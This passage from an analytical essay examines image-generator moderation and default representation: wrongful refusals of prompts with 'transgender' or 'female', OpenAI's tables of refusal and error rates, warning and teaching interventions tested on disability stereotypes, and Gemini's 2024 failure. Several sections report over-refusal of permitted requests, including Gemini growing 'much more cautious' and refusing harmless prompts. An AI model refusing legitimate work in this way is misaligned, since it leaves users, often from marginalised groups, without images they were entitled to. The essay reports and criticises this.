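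Generators already overuse symbols such as flags and rainbow pins. The 2023 audit treated flags as a possible sign of dehumanisation. In *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025), an artist typed "a queer person" and made a collage of six results. All but one of the people wore rainbow clothing or pins. Another artist collected 18 images from the same prompt and joked about how many rainbows they contained. Plenty of queer people do wear pins, and some survey respondents wanted to be able to add one themselves. The proposal would make that choice for users and remove the identity term they had typed.

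### Refusals in the 2023 audit

Ungless and colleagues encountered refusals while generating images for their audit. Stable Diffusion returned a black square and a warning about unsafe content for prompts including "A woman" and "Transgender man at a corporate event". "Transgender" triggered the filter more often than any other identity term. The same prompt could produce three pictures and one black square, so the filter was responding to the generated image rather than the prompt.

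The filter also let a lot through, and the researchers still received pornographic images from Stable Diffusion, some showing genitalia in detail. Users could therefore get a black square when they wanted a man at a corporate event, and pornography when the filter missed it. The paper gives no counts of either error, so readers can't calculate an error rate from it. Users see the same black square whether the filter has blocked a nude picture or a harmless one. The extra blocks for "transgender" don't prove that the filter was biased, because the model produced more nudity for transgender terms and even a perfect filter would have blocked more of those pictures.

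DALL·E 2 refused requests based on the text of the prompt. It rejected several prompts of the form "Portrait of a smiling … stroking … dog lying on couch" when the person was "trans", "transgender" or "cisgender", but accepted them for "man", "woman" or "person". The researchers suspect that "stroking" next to a trans status term set off the filter. Since prompts with "cisgender" were also rejected, the wording was probably the cause here too, though transgender users are the ones who need such terms to get pictures of themselves.

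### Refusals in the artists' study

Taylor and colleagues gave 13 queer artists in the United States five weeks of unlimited access to GPT-4 and DALL·E 3. The researchers recorded every prompt and held ten online workshops where the artists discussed their experiences.

One of them, P13 in the paper, makes homoerotic art. He tried 24 times to generate a picture from the word "intimacy". DALL·E 3 refused five times, and none of the pictures it produced showed a same-sex couple. He laid the pictures over a photograph of two men kissing at a protest, leaving gaps for the five refusals so that the kiss showed through. He compared the experience to the "dull trauma of never actually seeing ourselves represented".

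Blocking and the model's defaults both contributed to that result. "Intimacy" is not an identity term, so the absence of same-sex couples came from the model's defaults. Without the filter, P13 would have seen five more pictures, quite possibly of more straight couples.

In the study, DALL·E 3 rejected 401 of 2,092 prompts, or 19%. This figure doesn't measure wrongful refusals, because some artists wanted erotic images and some set out to test or break the model. One person submitted 713 prompts, about a third of the total. The researchers also built a simple statistical model to find which words were associated with rejection. The 40 words most strongly associated with it included "erotic" and "fetish", both near the top, but also "female", "body", "lgbtqia" and "multigender". "Male" was among the 40 words most associated with acceptance. The analysis ignores word order and includes words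 that appeared in as few as three prompts, so the result for a rare word such as "multigender" could come from one artist's experiments.

The finding about women has more support. One artist blamed a check for bare breasts when the generator refused her requests for a female sphinx in the style of the painter Gustave Moreau. Another, who makes crochet, reported far more resistance when trying to include women in a scene. Balestri cites earlier audits which found that commercial models moderated sexual and female-specific content more strictly than violent or male-specific content. A nudity filter can therefore make it harder to generate images of women, even when they are fully clothed.

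Many of the artists objected to the policy itself, not to mistakes in applying it. "How is a queer perspective Not Safe For Work?" P13 asked in one workshop. Taylor and colleagues suggest letting users opt in to lighter moderation, as some search engines do, while keeping rules against nonconsensual sexual images of real people. Developers could reply that they refuse to make erotic images of anyone, straight or queer. That position is consistent, but it places a heavier burden on people whose identities others already regard as sexual.

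Four participants in *Queering the Audits* (2026) raised a related objection at a workshop where they assessed an imagined filter for "sexually explicit" pictures on social media. They expected it to flag queer bodies regardless of context, including those of drag performers and transgender creators, and thought people would be unable to find out what had triggered a removal. Their prediction matches what the 2023 audit recorded for a real system.

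### How often systems refuse wrongly

The most useful published figures come from OpenAI's March 2025 addendum. The company tested its generator first with filters on the prompt and the finished image, then with the chat model also able to refuse requests. It scored how often the system produced a forbidden image and how often it refused a request that its rules allowed. The table converts those scores into error rates.

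| Test prompts | Forbidden image, filters only | Forbidden image, with chat refusals | Wrongful refusal, filters only | Wrongful refusal, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers, all topics | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Human testers, erotic content | 2.9% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% |
| Human testers, violent, abusive or hateful content | 8.6% | 4.8% | 8.3% | 20.5% |
| Machine-written, all topics | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
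| Realistic scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the human testers' prompts, letting the chat model refuse lowered the rate of forbidden images by 1.6 percentage points and raised the rate of wrongful refusals by 8.5 points. On realistic prompts, each rate moved by only 0.3 points. Refusal wrongly blocks more requests near the boundary of the rules than elsewhere, so the harm to a group depends on how often the system places that group's ordinary requests near the boundary. OpenAI did not break the figures down by identity, so an average of 0.7% could hide a much higher rate for prompts that contain "transgender".

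Developers sometimes accept wrongful refusals on purpose. At launch, OpenAI did not let users edit realistic photographs of children, and it tuned its age classifier to treat doubtful cases as children. In a test on about 4,000 images, the classifier recognised only 78% of realistic images of adults as showing adults. Few people would object to wrongful refusals that help prevent sexual images of children, but they are harder to justify when the harm being prevented is an unflattering picture of an adult.

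More recent documents are less informative. OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no rate of wrongful refusal. In both of its image model cards, Google DeepMind mentions work to reduce false positives but gives no rate. It does track "unjustified refusals" for its text model in the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

Researchers outside the companies have started to build their own tests. *OVERT* (2025) is the first large benchmark for wrongful refusal in image generators, with 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky and 1,785 unsafe ones, in nine categories. A test needs both kinds because a generator that never refused anything would get a perfect score on the harmless prompts.

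To find out whether an identity term causes refusals, researchers have to change only that term. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) did this with race, using prompts that asked Meta's image generator for "seductive" girls, which it ought to refuse. The paper found some evidence that the generator refused less often when the girl was Black than when she was white or Asian. The harm in this case came from too few refusals. An overall refusal rate doesn't show whether a filter blocks ordinary pictures of a group or fails to block abusive ones.

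Without such a comparison, a refusal is easy to misread. In July 2026 a subscriber to Google's image tools complained in a forum post, *Nano Banana Pro in Flow*, that the system had rejected "Businesswoman in a modern office" and "Farmer in a wheat field" as possible policy violations, though it accepted a portrait of a smiling woman. This is one person's account and may describe a temporary fault. A transgender user who encountered the same fault could reasonably but wrongly have blamed the word "transgender".

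Current filters also miss some harms that matter a great deal to the people depicted. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026), tests by The Guardian found that several chatbots removed religious head coverings from simulated portraits but refused some requests to remove dresses. The developers had set the limit at nudity, but a Muslim woman who covers her hair may regard both edits as a violation.

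### Whether a missing picture is better than a bad one

One argument for leaving a group out of generated images is that a bad picture can mislead the people who see it. A caricature can spread well beyond the person who typed the prompt, and viewers who know no transgender people may believe it. Survey respondents worried about this, and one interviewee feared that misrepresentation could lead to "violent stuff in the long run". Leaving the group out produces no caricature for viewers to believe, and the user can usually find a photograph instead.

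On the other side, a user can throw away a bad picture. People can also complain about it, as they did about DALL·E mini, which gives the developer a reason to improve the model. Suppressing the picture removes that evidence. It also influences viewers if a million generated office scenes never include a transgender colleague. The survey supports this side in one comparison, where respondents clearly preferred an unchanged model to one that silently dropped their terms. Nobody has asked them to compare either with an open refusal.

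The case for suppression should also depend on how often the pictures are bad and how bad they are. Let c be the share of a generator's pictures of a group that are badly wrong, and let k be the harm done by one such picture, counting the harm of a suppressed picture as 1. The average harm per request is then ck without suppression and 1 with it, so suppression is the better choice only if k is greater than 1/c.

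In the 2023 audit, 12% of the images for trans terms showed actual or implied nudity. If nudity were the only fault, the rule would be justified only if showing a nude image were more than eight times as bad as suppressing an image. If half the images were caricatures, showing a caricature would only have to be twice as bad. This threshold rises as models improve, so a rule that made sense for DALL·E mini can become indefensible a few years later.

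Withholding only the bad pictures is much easier to defend. Suppose a share c of pictures are bad, and a filter catches a share r of those but wrongly blocks a share f of the good ones. Suppose also that a blocked picture is as bad for the user as a suppressed one, and that a bad picture is k times as bad as either. The filter is worth having if k − 1 is greater than (1 − c)f / (cr). With c at 12%, r at 87% (the share of forbidden images that OpenAI's image check caught in Images 2.0) and f at 5.9% (the wrongful refusals from filters alone in its 2025 test), k has to be only about 1.5. These numbers come from three different systems, so they give only a rough idea of scale. If the filter wrongly blocked 30% of the good pictures of transgender people, the threshold would rise to about 3.5. The case for refusal therefore depends heavily on the filter's accuracy for the group concerned, which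 developers don't publish. It also assumes that the filter can recognise the fault, and a nudity filter won't catch a cartoonish face.

The value of k also varies with the user. A transgender woman who wants a picture for her own website will spot a caricature and discard it, so an unchanged model would only annoy her, while a block would leave her without a picture. A teacher who knows little about the subject may show the caricature to a class. Refusing the teacher's request could do some good, because the teacher would have to look for a photograph of a real person. Respondents saw the most danger in marketing and education, where users like the teacher must be common. But a generator usually cannot tell the two users apart, and a rule that blocks prompts containing the word "transgender" stops the woman every time she uses it to describe herself.

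Some objections can't be settled by adding up harms and benefits. People who use a word for themselves may feel insulted when a developer makes it unusable, even if the model would have drawn them badly. Others may feel that no number of good pictures can make up for a pornographic picture of someone like them. The two groups could accept all the figures above and still disagree about whether to suppress the word.

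## The case for warning or informing users

An image generator that can't distinguish a transgender woman making her own website from a teacher preparing a lesson could give both the picture with a note about what might be wrong with it. This would give the teacher a chance to reconsider without denying the woman the image she asked for. The identity term would stay in the prompt, and users, who know what the picture is for, would decide whether to use it. Like suppression, adding a note requires no retraining.

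Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, think a fully unbiased model is impossible, so the person typing the prompt will continue to have a last chance to stop a bad image from spreading. Many users know little about the people they want to show. In the paper's example, someone making a school flyer with disabled and nondisabled students probably means well, and might choose a different picture after learning what many disabled people dislike about the usual images of them.

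Whether a warning or notice works depends on what it says and when the user reads it. The table shows four designs for the prompt "a blind woman reading in a library", with invented wording.

| Design | When it appears | What the user might read |
|---|---|---|
| Label on the output | With every image made from certain identity terms | "This image might be offensive." |
| Notice of ignored terms | When the system drops a term | "To avoid misrepresentation, the word 'blind' was ignored." |
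| Teaching | Before the user chooses an image | A page on common stereotypes, with examples and better alternatives |
| AI feedback | After each image | "The woman wears a blindfold, which blind people don't generally do." |

The 2023 survey included the label and the notice among its seven proposals. The label received a mean rating of 3.0 out of 7, and the notice received 2.7. Mack and colleagues tested the other two designs, teaching and AI feedback. The two studies measured different things, so their results can't be used to rank all four designs.

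### Why respondents disliked labels and notices

Several respondents told Ungless and colleagues that an offensiveness warning wasn't a "real" solution, since the picture underneath would be the same. Some felt strongly that a warning on every image would suggest that being trans was offensive. The interviewees also worried that the public might come to associate non-cisgender people with offensiveness warnings or maturity ratings.

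A label on every picture also gives the user no information about any particular one. In the 2023 audit, about one picture in eight for trans terms contained nudity, so a blanket warning about nudity would have been wrong for the rest. A user who kept seeing the warning would probably learn to ignore it, or to connect it with the word "transgender".

In their comments, respondents preferred being notified that the system had ignored their terms to having it ignore them silently. Many added that the notice did not fix the problems of erasure and lost function, and some called it a "cop out".

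Some respondents accepted the offensiveness warning as an interim measure, which accounts for the second peak in its ratings, and a few described the notice as a short-term solution. Nobody asked them how long a temporary measure could last. A developer with a warning in place has less reason to hurry with a better fix, so the people who accepted a stopgap and those who called it a cop out may have differed mainly in how much they trusted developers to replace it.

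Neither proposal pointed out a specific fault. "This image might be offensive" leaves unclear whether the problem is the drawing or the person in it. A warning such as "The beard is a stereotype of transgender women" would make clear that the problem is the drawing. The survey can't show whether respondents would have liked that better or resented a machine commenting on which transgender women look typical.

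### An experiment with teaching and AI feedback

Mack and colleagues ran their experiment online with 103 adults in the United States who could view images comfortably. Thirty-five identified as disabled, 65 did not, and three preferred not to say. Participants imagined that their workplace, school or club had asked them for a presentation about people with disabilities, and that they had to use AI images because they had no good stock photographs.

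The researchers built a set of 50 images with DALL·E 3, using prompts such as "a person who is Deaf reading". Ten had no stereotype by the researchers' own coding. The other 40 came in equal numbers from four groups, which the researchers condensed from 17 stereotypes that disabled people had identified in an earlier study:

- images that invite pity, for example by showing someone sad or in pain
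- extraordinary or extreme images, such as superheroes and people with bionic limbs
- images centred on healthcare or death
- images with unnecessary or wrongly drawn assistive technology, including blindfolds on blind people

Each participant saw ten images, two from each group and two without a stereotype. They rated how likely they would be to use each image and how well it represented the person, on 7-point scales. Everyone then read a short disclaimer saying that AI tools can make mistakes, modelled on those in commercial products, and rated the same images again with their earlier answers in view.

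Between the two rounds, about half the participants read a one-page lesson on the four stereotypes. During the second round, about half saw AI feedback under each image, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o mini either described a stereotype or reported finding none. The researchers assigned the lesson and the feedback randomly and independently, so some people got both and some got only the disclaimer. This two-by-two design lets them separate the effect of each.

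The table gives the averages across all four groups and the p-value for each intervention, which is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.

| Measure | Mean before | Mean after | Teaching | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of using a stereotyped image | 4.08 | 3.74 | Lowered it (p = 0.01) | No significant effect (p = 0.52) |
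| How well a stereotyped image represents the person | 3.86 | 3.63 | No significant effect (p = 0.06) | No significant effect (p = 0.90) |
| Likelihood of using an image without a stereotype | 4.77 | 4.79 | No significant effect (p = 0.75) | No significant effect (p = 0.90) |
| Trust that AI tools represent disabled people well | 4.50 | 4.25 | No significant effect (p = 0.20) | No significant effect (p = 0.54) |

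Among people who read the lesson, the stated likelihood of using a stereotyped image fell by about 0.6 points, from 3.8 to 3.2 without AI feedback and from 4.2 to 3.6 with it. The paper describes taught participants as about 85% more likely to give a lower rating, but the odds rose by 85%, not the probability. Someone with an even chance of rating an image below a given point would have about a 65% chance after the lesson.

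The effect is real but modest. On average, participants who had the lesson still rated the stereotyped images only slightly below the middle of the scale, closer to undecided than to rejection. The lesson doesn't appear to have put people off pictures of disabled people in general, since ratings of the images without stereotypes hardly changed. But each person saw only two of those images, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

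The lesson's effect on ratings of how well the images represented disabled people was close to significant, though not significant, and was in the same direction as its effect on intended use. The results are therefore not good evidence that the lesson changed what people would do without changing what they thought.

In the group that read only the disclaimer, ratings of stereotyped images barely changed, which suggests that a general reminder about AI mistakes does little. The disclaimer was the closest the experiment came to testing a blanket label, although it didn't call anything offensive.

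Participants' confidence in their own judgement fell after the lesson (p = 0.007), though the researchers had expected it to rise. They suspect that people had been more confident before they understood how complicated the subject was. If so, the drop may be healthy, but it could also lead nervous users to leave disabled people out of the presentation altogether, which the experiment could not detect. The result needs some caution because the published table lists a standard error of zero for another term in the same model, which suggests a misprint or a problem with the fit.

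The study's design probably made the lesson look more effective than it is. Participants had just read which kinds of image to avoid when they were shown their old answers and invited to change them. Some may have lowered a rating because the researchers seemed to want it. Someone working to a deadline a month later might remember less of the lesson and be less concerned about following it. On the other hand, 56 of the 103 participants already described themselves as very or extremely familiar with disability, so the lesson might have more effect on the beginners it was designed to help.

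### Why the AI feedback did little

The AI feedback was often wrong. Mack and colleagues report a false positive rate of 4% and a false negative rate of 34%, but they calculated both as shares of all 50 images. The errors look much worse as shares of the images that the researchers gave each label.

| Researchers' label | AI feedback reported a stereotype | AI feedback reported none |
|---|---|---|
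| At least one stereotype (40 images) | 23 | 17 |
| No stereotype (10 images) | 2 | 8 |

The feedback missed 17 of the 40 stereotyped images, or 43%. It was wrong about 17 of the 25 images it marked as having no stereotype. Even if users had discarded every flagged image, those 17 would have remained, marked as free of stereotypes.

The paper also reports that the AI agreed with the researchers about 80% of the time on each type of stereotype. But each type applied to at least ten of the 50 images, so a program that never flagged anything could also have agreed with them up to 80% of the time.

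False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where fewer images may be stereotyped than in this deliberately bad set. If one image in five had a stereotype and the error rates stayed the same, the feedback would correctly flag about 12 out of 100 images and wrongly flag about 16, so most warnings would be about acceptable pictures of disabled people. These numbers are rough because the false alarm rate comes from only ten images.

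Participants often followed the feedback when it was wrong. They changed their ratings in line with it 50.7% of the time after a false alarm and 54.5% of the time after a missed stereotype. Some of those changes might have happened anyway, since people who rate an image twice don't always give the same answer. But the comments show that the feedback swayed some people. One disabled participant lowered their rating of a stereotype-free image by three points after reading the AI's advice. The same person raised their rating of a stereotyped image because the AI had found no stereotype, while noting that AI can make mistakes.

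The average effect was close to zero, which isn't surprising given the errors in both directions. But the experiment doesn't rule out a useful effect. The 95% interval for the feedback runs from roughly halving the odds of a higher rating to raising them by about 40%, just wide enough to include an effect as large as the lesson's.

GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model from 2024, and repeating the study with a current model, which would be far better at interpreting images, could turn out differently. Even a better model will make some errors, because people disagree about what counts as a stereotype. The researchers needed three rounds of practice to label images consistently. In their follow-up study, a woman with PTSD kept revising her prompt until the person in the picture showed the anger and stress she knew from her own life. The AI feedback then flagged the image as inviting pity, and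 she disagreed.

Even so, 40 of the 52 people who saw the feedback in the experiment called it helpful or very helpful, compared with 45 of the 52 who read the lesson. A developer who relied on user ratings would have concluded that both worked. These ratings came from people choosing images, most of whom were nondisabled. The experiment didn't ask disabled participants whether they would want generators to comment on pictures of people like them, the kind of question the 2023 survey asked non-cisgender people.

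### Users who wanted the person to look disabled

A warning can change users' behaviour only if they want to avoid stereotypes, and some participants didn't. One of the four people who found the AI feedback unhelpful wrote that stereotypes "aren't necessarily bad". Others noticed a stereotype, lowered their rating by a point and would still have used the image.

The most common reason was that participants wanted the person to "look" disabled. For some, this was the only test. "The wheel chair was all I needed to make my decision," one wrote. The lowest-rated image without a stereotype showed a person with bipolar disorder at a grocery store, and the main complaint was that the person didn't look disabled enough. This complaint makes some sense, because an audience can't tell that a presentation includes someone with bipolar disorder if nothing in the picture or caption indicates it. But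 wanting people to look disabled pushes users towards the most recognisable signs, which are often stereotypes.

Some users wanted images of disabled people to show suffering. One nondisabled participant objected that a man with epilepsy looked strong and confident. In the follow-up study, another participant repeatedly rejected images of disabled people acting independently because he thought they needed or wanted help. A one-page lesson that asks users to show disabled people doing everyday things contradicts what these users believe about disability and may not be enough to change their minds.

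Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025) found a similar limit in *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content*, which reports five experiments with 2,994 American adults. Making people aware of stereotypes in AI images didn't stop them from choosing stereotypical images they saw as harmless, though it could lead them to correct themselves over harmful ones. On this account, a warning is useful when it explains why an image does harm. People who think a blindfold is a convenient symbol for blindness have no reason to drop it just because they're told it's a stereotype. In Mack and colleagues' experiment, two disabled participants cut their rating of a blindfold image from 7 to 1 in the second round, but a nondisabled participant who had seen both the lesson and the feedback still wrote that the blindfold might show the woman was blind.

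Disabled participants tended to rate stereotyped images lower than nondisabled participants did, both before and after the interventions, but the sample was too small for a statistical test. If the difference is real, the people depicted start out more critical than the people choosing the pictures, which is a good reason to give users more information. Disabled participants didn't all agree. One with chronic fatigue praised an image of a tired-looking woman in a post office, which the researchers had classed as inviting pity, because on some days such an errand feels impossible. Another accepted a stereotype because it made the disability visible.

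### Spotting a fault and fixing it

Mack and colleagues also watched ten people use a working prototype for 90 minutes. Four of them had taken part in the experiment. The prototype generated images with DALL·E 3 and included the lesson and live AI feedback. Participants made 119 images, including images of blind people, people with PTSD and people with a limb difference.

Several people could see that an image was wrong but couldn't get a better one, some because they lacked the vocabulary. One man wanted a blind person to have a white cane instead of a wheeled walking frame, which he called a "stroller type deal". Another participant asked for "a person with one arm", got people in casts and slings, and got better results with "a person with a prosthetic arm".

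Users sometimes described something accurately and the generator still got it wrong. One participant, a former nail technician, remembered a blind client explaining that she poured a drink with one finger inside the glass to feel when it was full. The participant described this in increasing detail, but none of the five images showed it. By the end she doubted what the client had told her, saying "maybe it's not a thing." A warning would not have helped, because she had already seen that the images were wrong.

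The participants' own suggestions were more practical than a warning because they gave the user something to do next. Participants wanted the system to ask follow-up questions about vague prompts, suggest prompts that had worked for others, and show good examples alongside the bad ones. Neither the experiment nor the ten sessions tested these suggestions.

### Informing people about the model

When a prompt leaves identity open, users would need to know what the model usually produces, so a message about one image isn't enough. Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, tried to show this with composite portraits. Their software generates many images for a prompt such as "a doctor", lines up the faces, and takes the median colour at each point to produce a single blurred face that represents the model's typical output.

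In one study, 150 Americans saw portraits for 40 occupations and social roles, made with Stable Diffusion XL, an older open model. Another 141 saw a table listing the share of men and women and the average skin tone for each prompt. Both groups noticed the biases about equally well, but the portrait group took 56 seconds on average and the table group took 83.

People in both groups became more sceptical of AI. On a 5-point scale, agreement that AI treats groups equally fell from 3.39 to 2.64, and trust in AI outputs fell from 3.64 to 3.13. The study had no comparison group without information about bias, so some of the drop may come from asking the same questions twice. Mack and colleagues found no significant change in trust after their lesson, and many participants explained that the model sometimes does well and sometimes makes mistakes. The results may differ because a bad picture is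 easier to dismiss as a mistake than a pattern across 40 prompts is.

This scepticism may not change how people use a generator. In the supplement to *GLEaN*, participants were close to neutral on whether the information had changed how they use or think about AI image tools (3.15 out of 5). They agreed more strongly that they would support policies requiring companies to audit their outputs (4.12). Information about a model may therefore matter more for public pressure on developers than for how people use the model.

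The portraits can also mislead. Software classified the composite "volunteer" and "welfare recipient" as men, although the table shown to the other group put women at 58% and 56% of the underlying images. Different programs classified the composites and the underlying images, which may explain part of the mismatch, but a composite always hides variety. Ding and colleagues warn that portraits shared without an explanation could reaffirm the stereotypes they expose. The study measured participants' views of AI afterwards, but not their views of refugees or prisoners.

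### Labels for later viewers

These messages reach the person using the generator, but people who see the image after it is posted don't get the lesson or the feedback. A label on the image identifying it as AI-generated could inform them too. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025) tested ten label designs with 911 people and found that labels affected whether people believed that social media content came from AI.

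Telling people that an image is AI-generated may not reduce its effect on their biases. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) found in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* that people became more biased about race and gender after seeing sets of faces that lacked diversity, and less biased after seeing inclusive ones. They found no evidence that labelling the faces as AI-generated changed these effects. The evidence that stereotyped images harm viewers is mixed. Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) found in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* that stereotyped images of occupations didn't increase people's implicit association of brilliance with men, which was already fairly high.

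A label that explains the stereotype might help later viewers more than one that only mentions AI, but none of these studies tested such a label. The objection from the 2023 survey would also apply. If an offensiveness warning stayed on a picture of a transgender woman wherever it was shared, far more people would see the association that respondents feared than if the warning appeared only inside the generator.

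## The case for setting who appears by default

When a generator keeps drawing men for the prompt "a CEO", labels don't fix the pattern, because no single picture of a male CEO is wrong. To change the pattern, a developer has to decide who should appear when the user hasn't specified.

### Why an open prompt still produces someone in particular

A writer can mention "a person" without specifying a gender or skin colour, but a photorealistic picture has to show someone with a particular appearance. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that generators fill in what the prompt leaves open by approximating the distribution of their training data, including its biases.

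Developers also change who appears without meaning to. OpenAI found that filtering DALL·E 2's training data had created or amplified biases towards certain demographics. One reason, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), is that women appear in a disproportionate share of the pictures that filters for sexual content remove. The company loosened its broadest filters for DALL·E 3, which reduced the model's bias against drawing women. Filtering out sexual content can therefore make a generator draw fewer women in ordinary scenes.

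The exact wording matters too. The table breaks down Balestri's results by prompt and gives the percentage of faces that software classified as men's.

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2 | 13.5 |
| "an individual" | 92.0 | 10.2 |
| "a person" | 63.7 | 1.0 |
| "someone" | 27.5 | 0.5 |

OpenAI's model drew a man almost every time for the prompt "a human being" and a woman nearly three times in four for "someone". OpenAI probably didn't plan this, but it decides whether to keep it. A developer who leaves a model unchanged is therefore still choosing a default, even without checking what it is.

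### Four standards and ten CEOs

A developer can leave the model's default proportions unchanged, match real proportions, show equal numbers, or over-represent groups that are scarce in reality. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, illustrate the last three options with a request for ten pictures of CEOs. As a rough indication of a model's defaults, *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that men appeared in 73.9% of 134 Midjourney pictures of people in various occupations. The labour statistics come from *Newer Is Not Fairer*.

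| Standard | Women among ten CEOs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The model's habit | 2 or 3 | Midjourney's average across 67 occupations |
| Real proportions, largest US companies | 1 | Women are about 10% of Fortune 500 CEOs |
| Real proportions, all US chief executives | 3 | Women are 31% in labour statistics |
| Equal numbers | 5 | Half and half |
| Over-representation | 6 to 10 | Women outnumber men; Richter and colleagues use ten |

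Matching real proportions is more open to dispute than it sounds, because the result depends on the reference group. The share of women triples when the reference group changes from Fortune 500 chief executives to all American chief executives, and it would change again in another country. Many prompts have no obvious reference group. For "cleaner", *Newer Is Not Fairer* uses 46% women, an average of janitors (29%) and housekeeping staff (89%). For "scientist", it uses 48%, although women are about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists.

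Showing each group equally often requires no population statistics and works well enough when there are only two categories, but it is harder to defend for race. OpenAI's tests sort people into seven racial groups, so an even split would give each group 14% of the pictures, and hardly any country has a population like that. Few people have argued for over-representation in image generation. Richter and colleagues quote one suggestion that temporarily over-representing a group, for example in advertisements, could make people more aware of discrimination.

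Most users ask for one or a few pictures, so a developer also has to decide how to apply proportions to individual results. If a generator picks each CEO's gender at random, with a 10% chance of a woman, about 35% of users who ask for ten pictures will see no women (0.9^10). If the chance is 31%, only about 2% will. A generator that always draws the most common type of CEO will show every user ten men, even though its developer could claim to follow the statistics. The developer therefore has to vary the pictures deliberately to match real proportions, just as they would to show equal numbers.

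### How OpenAI changed its defaults

OpenAI made its first public attempt in 2022, when its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". The technique aimed to reflect "the diversity of the world's population" more accurately, which made the world's population another reference group. About half the world's people are women, so the new standard for gender was close to equal numbers, even though only 8% of American firefighters are women.

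In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI gave no starting figure, so the share could have risen from 2% to 24% or from 8% to 96%. The result shows that users noticed the variety, but not whether they wanted it or whether people from the groups depicted thought the images were good.

OpenAI changed who appears by default in DALL·E 3 images by having ChatGPT rewrite open-ended prompts, a method that *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) also tested with users. The people in images from an early trial were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to add more varied descriptions. For example, ChatGPT turned the prompt "A portrait of a veterinarian" into several detailed scenes with different people.

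OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting a prompt can change its meaning, introduce new biases, and conflict with what the user wanted. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. The company scored several configurations on how well they produced the behaviour it wanted. The untuned system scored 60.8, and the best version, which passed each prompt through a second language model, scored 77.1. OpenAI launched a simpler version that scored 64.0, citing speed and user experience. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another, but on this measure the launched version achieved about a fifth of the best version's improvement.

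OpenAI's March 2025 addendum on GPT-4o's built-in image generator has the company's most detailed published figures on who appears by default. OpenAI tested prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor" and compared the results with DALL·E 3's.

| People in pictures of individuals | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o's generator |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
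| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% |

The newer generator drew a wider range of people overall, but it drew East Asian people less often, and neither model drew anyone in the darkest category of skin tone. The table also seems to contradict the 2023 system card, which described DALL·E 3's people as mostly female. The card's description was based on requests from early users, while the 2025 test used the company's own list of prompts, so a model's measured default depends partly on the prompts chosen.

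An average can also hide how little a generator's output varies on a single prompt. OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times, and 54% of the prompts about individuals produced the same gender every time. If every prompt had a 21% chance of producing a woman, fewer than 1% would have done so. Some prompts must therefore produce men nearly every time, while others produce most of the women. Pictures of groups were far more balanced, at 56% men, and every group prompt produced a mix of genders over the 20 runs.

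OpenAI wrote that its data implied no single "correct" balance. It wanted the generator to show a relevant range of people, not only the most common demographics, and eventually to use defaults suited to each user's location. Local defaults would settle which country's statistics to use. They would also show fewer women in senior jobs to users in places where few women hold those jobs.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) gives 12 May 2026 as the retirement date for DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 include no measurement of who appears by default, so anyone who wants to know the company's current defaults has to rely on outside audits.

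### What went wrong with Gemini

Google launched image generation in its Gemini app at the start of February 2024 and switched off pictures of people about three weeks later, after users had received historically absurd images. Richter and colleagues mention images of indigenous people in German uniforms from the Second World War, and call such pictures morally repellent because they cast groups that the Nazi regime persecuted as its soldiers.

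Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google wanted the feature to work for its users all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity, so Google tuned Gemini to show a range. Google still expected Gemini to follow prompts that specified an identity, such as "a Black teacher in a classroom", or a particular historical scene.

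Raghavan said that the tuning failed to account for "cases that should clearly not show a range" and that the model became much more cautious over time, refusing some harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive. Google promised extensive testing before turning the feature back on. In a note to staff, chief executive Sundar Pichai called the results "completely unacceptable" and listed further changes, including new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing (Michigan Public, 2024).

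A prompt for a German soldier in 1943 and the prompt "a CEO" both lack identity terms, so a system that checks only for those terms will vary the people in both. To treat them differently, it has to detect that the first prompt leaves very little open about who should appear. OpenAI later published a test of this problem, using prompts such as "The founding fathers". DALL·E 3 showed the expected people 92% of the time and GPT-4o's generator 97%. At 97%, about three in every hundred such requests would still produce a wrong picture, and some of those pictures would be as embarrassing as Gemini's.

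The episode is good evidence that a badly targeted default can offend almost everyone, including members of the groups it was meant to include. It is much weaker evidence against varying who appears in images of football players, an aim Raghavan defended while apologising for the result.

Google's newer models draw people again, but not with the range that Raghavan described. In Balestri's test, 93.7% of the people Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew looked like women, and 95.9% looked white. Google may have dropped the earlier tuning, or it may apply something similar only in the Gemini app, which Balestri's test bypassed by using the API.

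### What 719 Americans considered appropriate

Developers had been setting defaults for years without much evidence of what users wanted. Richter and colleagues used the survey site Prolific to recruit 719 people in the United States, a sample representative in age, sex and ethnicity.

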